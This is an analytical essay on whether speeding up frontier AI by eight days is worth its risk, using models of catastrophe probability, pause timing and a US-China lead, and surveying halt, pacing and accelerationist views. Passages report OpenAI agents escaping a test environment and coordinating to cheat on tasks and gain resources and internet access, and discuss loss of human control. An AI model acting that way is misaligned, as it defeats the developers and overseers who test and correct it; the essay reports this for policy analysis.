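In Gan's 18-month scenario, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes that its probability at full speed is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Half of the danger in the scenario is state risk and half is step risk. Three quarters of it falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

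Gan compares full speed with a policy under which the company first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months and does not advance capabilities. The company then follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of its compute for development instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

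The 8% risk assumes that safety productivity is 0.69 times Gan's central value, the lowest level at which this policy keeps hazard below a ceiling of 0.0492 a month. At the central value, the policy leaves a 2% risk. The 75% figure for full speed uses the central value and would be higher at the lower productivity, so comparing it with the 8% understates the policy's effect.

Nobody has measured safety productivity in terms of hazard. Gan's central value is that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan worked backward to this figure from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that outside assessors and a government limit on risk could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan represented these rules as a 12-month pause at the start and solved for the productivity that would give 40%. The year of research had to reduce the hazard ahead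 from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting added only 0.018, because the first model in the scenario is not very dangerous. The productivity estimate depends on the project's guess about what the rules could achieve.

In the same scenario, a lasting 5% increase in compute raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.5%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the same increase would add about 0.15 percentage points. Whether the extra compute raises or lowers the risk depends on how much of the later hazard a month of safety research removes, which no one has measured. If a month removed less than about 2%, the extra compute would slightly lower the risk, because the company would spend less time at dangerous levels of capability.

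The effect of delay also depends on when it comes. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capabilities research to 7.7% of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The company waits while its model is still fairly safe and its compute keeps growing, so it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the early pause could add risk.

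### How much risk are AI's benefits worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines whether society should adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but may immediately kill everyone. The highest acceptable chance of extinction depends mostly on risk aversion, which here describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit, while at 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people become.

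| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a 7.1% chance of extinction. Halving the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, would justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live, and that longer lives keep their value when people are already rich.

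In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and they expect it to take over society's main decisions. They find that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI if that chance could not be brought to zero. This cautious conclusion also depends on limited gains from consumption. Only unlimited gains can overturn it, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

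Neither verdict determines what a month is worth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends too little on safety research, but it could spend more without changing the speed of AI development. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and says that if it does, it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Someone could accept a 29% chance of extinction if the choice were now or never, and still want to wait a year if that would cut the chance to 20%.

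In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom does include progress in safety. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching it at once would lengthen people's lives on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If life expectancy would rise only to 60 years, that limit falls to 33%.

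When waiting is possible, Bostrom gives this formula for the delay that maximizes expected years of life:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The chance of catastrophe from an immediate launch is p, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

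Bostrom sets m₀ at 0.025 a year, or about 0.0021 a month, almost the same as the lower state risk in the invented example. If safety research removes 3% of the risk each month, waiting is better under his formula whenever the initial risk is above about 6%. At an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is a little over three years. Concern for people now alive can therefore justify waiting, but it favors speed when safety research is slow. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is better under the formula even at a 50% chance of catastrophe.

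In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the paper supports no particular policy and leaves future generations for later work. Leaving them out matters a great deal, because ordinary deaths can count as state risk for people now alive but do not end humanity. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival would exclude these deaths from w, and might then find very little state risk to weigh against a month of safety research.

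### The effect of discounting

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. In Bostrom's basic model, it favors waiting to launch AI, because most of the benefit is extra centuries of life far in the future, while the risk of dying from the launch is immediate.

The best length of delay can change greatly even when the initial risk and the rate of safety progress stay the same. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting is 8 months. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best, because waiting postpones a better life. Adding mild risk aversion brings the best delay back to 1.1 years.

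In Jones's model, the effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, discounting less cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable chance from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. People who care equally about the distant future could therefore accept very different risks if they disagree about how much AI will reduce death rates.

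### Other dangers that AI might remove

Another argument for acceleration is that it could prevent more catastrophes than it causes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the speed of technological development affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever occurs. Faster development may raise the danger in each period, but it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes society richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. The danger can therefore rise and then fall as wealth grows (a Kuznets curve), and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

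*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's argument in similar terms: more danger each year can be worthwhile if there are fewer dangerous years. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize models that treat zero technological growth as perfectly safe. They argue that once any dangerous technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

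This result depends on progress ending some existing state risk. It also applies only to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies, including those that protect people. A policy that gives AI companies more compute is much narrower. If it brings dangerous systems forward but leaves vaccines, secure software and safety research on their old schedule, the argument does not apply. A richer society also has to choose to spend its money on safety before the danger arrives, which may be difficult if wealth and danger both grow within a few months.

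The order in which technologies arrive can also matter. McAleese argues that delaying superintelligence would leave humanity to face other new technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, without its help. That is a reason to want superintelligence first, but only if it is likely to be safe. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs background dangers against the danger of the transition to advanced AI. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, but called any such estimate very speculative.

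For decisions made in 2026, part of the state risk comes from AI itself, because people can misuse existing models to attack computer networks or help make weapons. A stronger model might help defenders repair their systems, or it might give attackers better tools. An assessor who puts state risk at 0.01 a month because of current AI therefore has to explain why the next system would reduce that risk.

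### When is safety research most productive?

Many people in AI safety think that research on nearly finished, highly capable systems is worth more than research done earlier. McAleese gives two reasons. Researchers working later can be more confident they are studying the kind of system that will matter, and more capable models may understand instructions better and behave more reliably. Amodei argues that today's models have already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

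Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists but its developers have not yet fully deployed it. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. To show the effect of rapid early gains followed by diminishing returns, he assumes for illustration that safety work reduces the danger by 5% a year before the system exists, by 70% a year for the first three to four months afterward, by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

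A month of research removes about 0.4% of the danger at the early rate of 5% a year, and about 9.5% at the late rate of 70% a year. This difference is a strong reason to spend time late, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone should reach the system sooner. If developers reach the system a month early and also deploy it a month early, they lose a month of early research and gain no late research, so the danger ends up about 0.4% higher. If they reach it on the original date and pause for a month, they keep the early research and add a month of late research.

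Reaching advanced capabilities sooner helps only when something limits the total time before launch and developers use the time saved for a longer pause. The limit might come from other dangers, deaths from disease or an approaching rival. In that case, replacing an early month with an extra month of pause removes far more danger without moving the launch date.

In Bostrom's model, arriving sooner is better in many cases, because he counts deaths and discounts later benefits. If the system would take five years to develop and the initial risk is 20%, he finds it best to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. At an initial risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the system would have become available without acceleration. Bostrom thinks the length of the final pause is easier to influence than the arrival date, and that a small change in the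 pause probably matters more than an equally small change in the date. But a permit reform brings the date forward without committing anyone to a pause.

Gan also tests the value of late research by varying when a 12-month pause begins on the 18-month path. During the pause, the company shifts its research compute to safety. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, pausing at the very start is best and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the path, because a later pause leaves more of the earlier development unprotected. Waiting becomes clearly better only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless for the final systems. The best pause then begins at month 9.2 and lowers the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8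 for a pause at the start.

Gan and Bostrom differ mainly over how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system while researchers study it. In Bostrom's main model, catastrophe comes with deployment, so the harm from a late pause is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime and benefits arrive later. In Gan's model, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, and by about month 16 another month of research at the usual level of effort adds more danger than it removes. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 did their damage during testing. This supports Gan's assumption that a system can be dangerous before release, but it doesn't show how large the danger would be in a more capable system under better security.

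A late pause also has to begin before the danger becomes too great. Gan caps total hazard at 0.15 a month in the case where research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. Only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep hazard below the cap. Too much of what a company learns in an earlier pause has lost its value by the time it builds the final systems, and a later pause begins after hazard has already passed the cap. The company would have about ten weeks to recognize the right moment and stop, and a policy that sped up this part of the path would leave it less time.

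## How different worldviews judge the same acceleration

Suppose the permit reform comes to a vote. It would bring frontier AI forward by about eight days and let utilities build power lines that lower electricity bills for homes and factories. People who follow the AI debate would disagree about it, and some who voted the same way would have incompatible reasons. Few have commented on a measure this small, so one has to infer most of their views from what they have written about larger measures.

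### People who want a halt

Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). People who share this fear often think that a slowdown only postpones the disaster. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough: "You need to stop the car!" After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have described the company's offer more fairly than 50.

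In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks.

For someone who expects safety research to fail, losing eight days matters mainly because it leaves less time for political action. Eight days is very little compared with an indefinite moratorium, but it could still affect the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that governments agree on a halt that would prevent the catastrophe. Eight days is about a quarter of a month, so passing the reform lowers the chance of survival by about a quarter of a percentage point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan for the years to 2040 reasoned similarly. They put the chance of extinction or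 lost human control at 98% if the major companies carry on as before, and valued any delay because it leaves time for "some miracle".

Supporters of a halt would therefore vote against the reform as drafted, but some could accept it if it restricted the hardware. Krueger thinks a ban on new data centers would not be enough, and wants to control the chips inside them. In a paper written with a team of 26 researchers, he proposes that manufacturers stop making chips for training AI and build chips that can only run approved models. The team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. A permit reform limited to data centers with the new chips would give customers more AI without allowing larger training runs. It might still accelerate research somewhat, because approved models could help people look for better algorithms.

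Most of these people would change their minds only if they saw a method that reliably predicts how a more capable system will behave before anyone builds it. Events of the past year have instead strengthened their view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the book of the same name, describes groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access.

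### People who want to pace development

Supporters of pacing also fear a catastrophe, but they think researchers can use extra time to prevent one. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers work, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his September essay, he argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were so limited that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely.

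The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of the 2030 arrival the project otherwise expects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why the plan doesn't wait longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. As hardware improves, a university's computers could eventually be enough to train such a system.

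For the near term, Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China is determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American developers resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing.

These positions lead to different votes. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation deal with how companies assess, test, train and use their models, and more compute would not violate them. He could probably accept eight days of acceleration, at least if his speed limits were in force. The AI Futures Project would be more reluctant to add research compute without an agreement with China. But compute keeps growing under Plan A, in data centers that both countries can inspect, with a shared ceiling on capabilities. A reform that required new data centers to accept inspection and limit capabilities research would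 fit that plan fairly well.

Such a condition would not satisfy everyone who wants a halt. The commenter who hoped for a miracle trusts only a few theoretical researchers, whose work needs almost no compute, and so concluded that the less compute in the world, the better. That objection applies to the data center whatever rules its owner follows. The commenter also wants penalties for sharing new discoveries, while Plan A would make all AI research public so that governments and outside scientists can check it.

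The line between halting and pacing is not sharp. A member of the AI Futures Project told the commenter that Plan S, the project's outline of a longer shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A". More supporters of pacing would presumably move toward halting if another year of safety research produced no measurable gain, while a proven way to align superintelligence would move them away from it.

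### People who want their own country ahead

Some people assume that someone will build powerful AI in any case, so they see the choice as one between developers. In a post about why safety advocates did not oppose AI companies, Astral Codex Ten used invented dates to pose the dilemma: would these advocates prefer that OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048? Someone who trusts OpenAI much more than the others may prefer the earliest date. In the United States, this view has had support from both parties. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), the Biden and Trump administrations both made the government the "chief enabler" of American companies in the race.

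People with this view would support the reform if the new compute stayed in their country. For those who simply want to win, the eight days are a benefit in themselves. The IFP, more cautiously, wants a longer American lead to gain "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated research, so for its purposes the eight days help only if someone later uses them to go more slowly.

Theft could undermine both versions, because a rival that copies the best models soon after they are finished gains almost as much from the reform as the leader does. A reliable way to verify an agreement would also weaken the case, because both countries could then slow down.

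### People who see AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption takes longest, because organizations have to change how they work and, in fields such as medicine, satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and safety engineering.

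If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a hospital that needs five years to adopt a new tool will hardly notice whether the model behind it appeared eight days earlier. The vote would then depend on the lower electricity bills. They also oppose restricting access to AI in the hope of preventing catastrophe. They think restrictions would concentrate power, and would prefer to help society withstand attacks and accidents.

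The break-ins of July 2026 are awkward for the view that AI is a normal technology, because the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked had not chosen to adopt them. Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays the harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could answer that no one was hurt, the damage was small, and companies can prevent a repeat with better security. That argument would be much harder to defend if new capabilities began to cause large economic or physical effects within weeks.

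Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that if he is wrong about the speed of change, and AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then "none of this really matters one way or the other".

### People who think delay is the main harm

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that failing to develop superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The post attributes AI progress to improving hardware and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and leave only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. This is an argument against a long pause, but it gives little support to the permit reform, because forgoing eight days of acceleration would not end the investment boom.

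Other optimists concede much to their critics. *The Cost of Abundance*, from the newsletter Hunchfox (2026), forecasts about $3.8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2023 to 2030, most of it probably unprofitable. It also forecasts fewer entry-level jobs and more power for those who already have it. It still favors building, because cheap and plentiful intelligence would help people make discoveries, teach and cure diseases faster.

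A better reason to care about getting powerful AI eight days sooner is that it could save people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would end all these deaths on arrival. Eight days would then save nearly 1.4 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or about 0.017%. Someone who gives every living person equal weight and ignores future generations should therefore accept the reform if it raises the chance of extinction by less than 0.017 percentage points. The higher death rate in Bostrom's model raises this limit to about 0.05 points.

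In the earlier invented example, which assumed a 20% risk and safety research that removes 3% of it each month, the risk rose by 0.1 percentage points. That is above both limits, so even a person who cares only about the living should vote no given those figures. If safety research were slower, the same person should vote yes. The estimated benefit is also an upper bound, because new drugs need trials and factories. If those steps limit how fast medicine improves, a model that arrives eight days early might save almost no one.

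People with other views also feel the harm of delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Alexander argues that accelerationists (people who want technology to advance as fast as possible) could get most of what they want under Plan A, which he imagines bringing a cure for cancer by 2035.

### People who object to the industry's power

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, would object to starting with the eight days. It describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a technology that will solve every problem can be used to justify any present drawback, including the energy that data centers use. The institute adds that warnings about extinction, like the companies' promises, make current systems look more powerful than they are and draw attention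 away from the people those systems affect.

The institute's case is about who pays and who decides. It argues that households help pay for new infrastructure through taxes and higher energy bills, while AI companies keep most of the gains. It also argues that predictions about AI treat workers as people to whom a great change will happen, although nurses, for example, know more than software engineers about what AI should do in a hospital. The institute cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That survey predates the advances of 2026, but the argument about costs and control doesn't depend on it.

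People with these concerns would want to know whether the reform would lower bills or data centers would use the extra power. Some would support it if AI companies paid for the grid connections, nearby residents could refuse a project, and workers had a say in how employers used the resulting AI. Those who object to the concentration of corporate power would still oppose it because it makes the largest companies larger. An eight-day delay would neither help nor hurt most of this group.

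These objections and the fear of extinction can lead people to vote the same way. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. Krueger takes this as a sign that voters want to pause AI itself. But some of them may only have wanted lower bills, and a limit on training runs would not give them that.

### Where the disagreements lie

People who believe AI could be catastrophic still disagree about acceleration. Hobbhahn and Räuker described four positions among people concerned with AI safety. Some opposed anything that would bring advanced AI sooner. Others accepted a little acceleration as a side effect of safety research, and a third group accepted a little in order to keep the best systems in careful hands. Very few thought the alignment problem was close enough to solved for acceleration to be good in itself. Hobbhahn and Räuker could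 not show that any of the first three positions was clearly best, because each depended on further beliefs. Most of the disagreement about the permit reform is over five questions.

*The probability of catastrophe.* A higher estimate does not always make eight days more valuable. If a month of safety research removes 3% of the cumulative hazard, and one ignores the danger of waiting, then losing eight days of research raises the probability of catastrophe by:

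- 0.07 percentage points if the probability is 10%
- 0.14 points if it is 20%
- 0.29 points if it is 63%, where the effect is greatest
- 0.06 points if it is 98%

Someone who is almost certain of disaster therefore loses about as much from eight fewer days of research as someone who thinks disaster unlikely. The pessimist has a strong reason to oppose the reform only if those days might be used for something else, such as agreeing on a halt.

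People disagree about how much safety research could achieve with more time. Amodei hopes for large gains from a year or two. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI systems helping with the research. In the discussion of Plan A, another participant suggested people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. This person would use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem or decide never to build superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that doing this for the whole population would take at least 30 years and perhaps more than 60. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks technical safety research is worth serious effort even if alignment is very hard, and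 disagrees with those who would abandon it to campaign for restraint.

*Whether rivals would stop.* In Carlsmith's two-country example, a country estimates a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has a reason to rush as well, but one that expects restraint would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger, and one that doesn't may race regardless. A single permit reform would change a rival's plans very little, but many together might convince it that no one intends to slow down.

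*How future people count.* Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while an eight-day delay would barely affect them. Anyone who gives those generations substantial weight will therefore accept much less than 0.017 points of extra risk to get superintelligence eight days earlier. The same concern can count against a permanent halt, because people in the distant future would then never have the benefits of superintelligence. So both wolajacy and some supporters of pacing can appeal to the long term, but they disagree about what happens after a pause.

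*Whether governments can be trusted with controls.* A worldwide halt would need governments to monitor chips and punish violations for decades. Amodei wants officials to be able to block dangerous models under a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects judgments to be disputed under any procedure, but prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks. The IFP warns against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. Carlsmith fears that international restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian states gain on their rivals. He is less pessimistic about regulation within a single country, but still fairly pessimistic. Even one signatory of the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

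Trust in government also determines how much a condition is worth. Someone who expects strict enforcement might accept the permit reform in return for a limit on research compute, but someone who expects the next administration to drop the limit would count all eight days against the reform.

| View | How likely is catastrophe? | Does safety work use time well? | Would rivals stop? | Do future people matter to the verdict? | Can governments run the controls? | Likely vote |
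|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Very likely | Too slowly | Possibly, under a verified treaty | Yes, as a reason to stop | They have to | No, unless the chips can only run approved models |
| Pace | A serious risk that people can reduce | Yes | Possibly; Amodei is more doubtful | Yes, as a reason for care | Yes, with safeguards | Divided; more would agree to a version with limits on research |
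| Own country first | Opinions vary | Mainly if the right country leads | Not without pressure | Rarely | At home, yes | Yes, if the compute stays at home |
| Normal technology | Unlikely | Ordinary safety work does | Less important | Little | Yes for ordinary rules, no for restricting access | Yes, if the other benefits are real |
| Delay is the harm | Low enough to accept | Too slowly to justify waiting | Doubtful | Opinions vary | Mostly no | Yes |
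| Industry power | Not the main concern | Not the main concern | The race serves as an excuse | Present harms come first | Only if independent of the companies | No, unless companies pay and residents agree |

### Deciding when the views conflict

A legislator who isn't sure which view is right can weight each by credence, meaning the probability that it is correct. Take four accounts of what eight days of acceleration would do to the chance of catastrophe. The example of a possible halt gives an increase of 0.25 percentage points, and the example of useful safety research gives 0.1. If AI is a normal technology, there is no effect. If the world is already dangerous and AI would make it safer, the earlier example gave a decrease of 0.07 points. A legislator who assigns these accounts credences of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% gets:

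0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.066

An increase of 0.066 points is equivalent to more than 5 million expected deaths among people alive today. It exceeds both limits, 0.017 and 0.05 points, so the legislator should vote no. But if the credence in a possible halt falls from 20% to 5%, and the other 15% goes to normal technology, the increase drops to about 0.03 points, which is between the two limits, and the vote could go either way. The decision depends on a credence that no one can check, so a legislator who has already decided how to vote can choose a credence that supports that vote.

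Weighting by credence also needs a common scale. The four accounts are easy to average because they all concern the chance of catastrophe. The AI Now Institute's objection that the public pays while companies profit can't be included until someone decides how to weigh unfair electricity bills against expected deaths. Disagreement about future people causes a different problem. If extinction would also prevent a thousand times as many future lives as there are people alive now, the acceptable increase in risk becomes about a thousand times smaller. Even a 1% credence in one of the accounts that involve catastrophe can then outweigh all the reform's ordinary benefits, and the views with smaller stakes hardly affect the result.

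The other method is to reject any measure that would cause a large loss according to any of the views. It does not require credences or a common scale, since each group judges the loss by its own standards. The IFP's criteria for low-regret measures come close to this. They require low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely, little or no slowdown in the spread of existing AI, and no systematic disadvantage for cautious companies and countries. But they mainly protect people who think the danger may be exaggerated. None of them covers how much a measure would speed up frontier AI, which is the loss that supporters of a halt would care about most.

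Requiring that no option be a large loss under any view can also rule out every option. By the figures above, a supporter of a halt would expect passing the reform to lower the chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point, a loss of about 20 million expected lives. Someone who thinks delay is the main harm would expect rejecting it to lose up to 1.4 million lives. If both losses count as large, neither vote is acceptable. In practice the existing law would then stay in force, which favors whoever prefers it. Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and someone would have to decide which views are serious enough to justify a veto.

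Raising the threshold for what counts as a large loss avoids this deadlock but lets small accelerations accumulate. If an eight-day acceleration is small enough to pass, 20 measures of that size could each pass and together bring frontier AI forward by about five months. A legislature could prevent this by limiting the total acceleration and counting each new measure against that limit.

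## Speeding up one country to gain time for safety

Some people who worry about advanced AI still want the leading country to go faster. They reason that a country with a narrow lead risks being overtaken if it slows down, while one with a wide lead can stop when AI becomes dangerous, spend months on safety research and still be ahead. This is part of the IFP's case for its seven recommendations for extending the US lead, including the two on electricity and data centers.

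Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of capability eight months before China. American developers could pause there for about eight months without being overtaken. A policy that widened the gap to a year would let them pause for about that long.

Such a policy reduces risk only if it widens the leading country's lead over its rival and that lead lasts, which it won't if the rival steals or quickly copies the leader's models. Someone in the leading country has to spend the extra time on safety instead of moving further ahead, and the rival must not speed up enough in response to cancel the gain. The argument also assumes that once the leader has built its system safely, the rival's system no longer poses much danger.

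### How large the lead is

In August 2026 the IFP put the US lead over China at about eight months in capability and about ten times in compute, the latter a figure it attributes to forthcoming work. It put the US advantage in chip production at 50 to 100 times. China makes up some of the difference by buying chips the US government allows, smuggling others, possibly ordering them through front companies, and renting compute abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on NVIDIA chips in Thailand.

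The IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven more months, a figure the IFP describes as a US industry estimate. It says policy could extend the lead to over two years in the best case.

The eight-month and seven-month estimates add up to 15 months, so the other measures would have to add more than nine to bring the total above 24. The estimates also overlap, because a rival with fewer chips would already gain less by copying. The IFP notes that small models learn less from the outputs of a large one.

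Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a similar range, a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government acts on both chips and copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because they would slow its competitors. Independent evidence covers only the existing lead. In a comparison that ran to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In June 2026, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that China had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected.

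### Slowing the rival or speeding the leader

The leading country can widen its lead by slowing its rival, through export controls and better security, or by speeding itself up, through power plants, cheaper chips and visas for researchers. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of AI capability in January 2029 and the rival in September of that year, and that either kind of policy adds four months to the lead.

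| Policy | Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches the level | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2029 | September 2029 | 8 months |
| Slow the rival | January 2029 | January 2030 | 12 months |
| Speed the leader | September 2028 | September 2029 | 12 months |

Both policies allow a 12-month pause, which ends in January 2030 if the rival is slowed down and in September 2029 if the leader is sped up. Speeding up the leader adds no time before the rival arrives. It only moves four months from before the leader reaches the dangerous level to after. If the leader then chooses not to pause, speeding it up has brought the dangerous system forward by four months, whereas slowing the rival would not have changed when that system arrived.

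Trading early time for a longer pause can still be worthwhile if, as Bostrom expects, safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists. But a leader that is eight months ahead already has the most productive months, so the trade only adds time at the end of its pause. At Bostrom's illustrative rates, that extra time removes about 2.4% of the danger a month, compared with 0.4% for the early time it gives up.

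At those rates, speeding up the leader lowers risk if there is more than about an 18% chance that the leader uses the extra time. This threshold ignores the danger of keeping the system during the pause. A government that would not use the eight months it already has is unlikely to use an additional month. If safety research is equally productive throughout, speeding up the leader can't lower risk, because at best the leader regains the research time it gave up.

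The permit reform discussed in earlier sections would add at most eight days to the lead. Export controls can also speed up the leading country when chips are scarce.

### How long the leader can wait

A leader that stops may have longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the 18-month scenario to two countries. The rival advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If both kinds of progress keep the same underlying rates, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after:

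catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + d × G / a)

Here G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the rival's own research, and d is the share of the remaining gap that the rival closes each month by learning from the leader. As the rival gets closer, it has less to learn, so it slows down. In Gan's scenario, a rival 6 months behind needs 12 months to catch up. These figures come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers from them that the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

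Gan then tests what happens if the rival is slower and the leader spends its longest possible pause on safety research.

| Change to the rival | Longest pause by the leader | Chance of catastrophe after that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Learns from the leader half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

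If both countries race instead, the chance is 80%. The formula also gives a rough check on the IFP's estimate for chip controls. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the rival's research compute to a tenth would make its own research about 3.2 times slower and add seven or eight months to the catch-up time. That roughly matches the IFP's "several months", although the IFP is estimating the lead itself.

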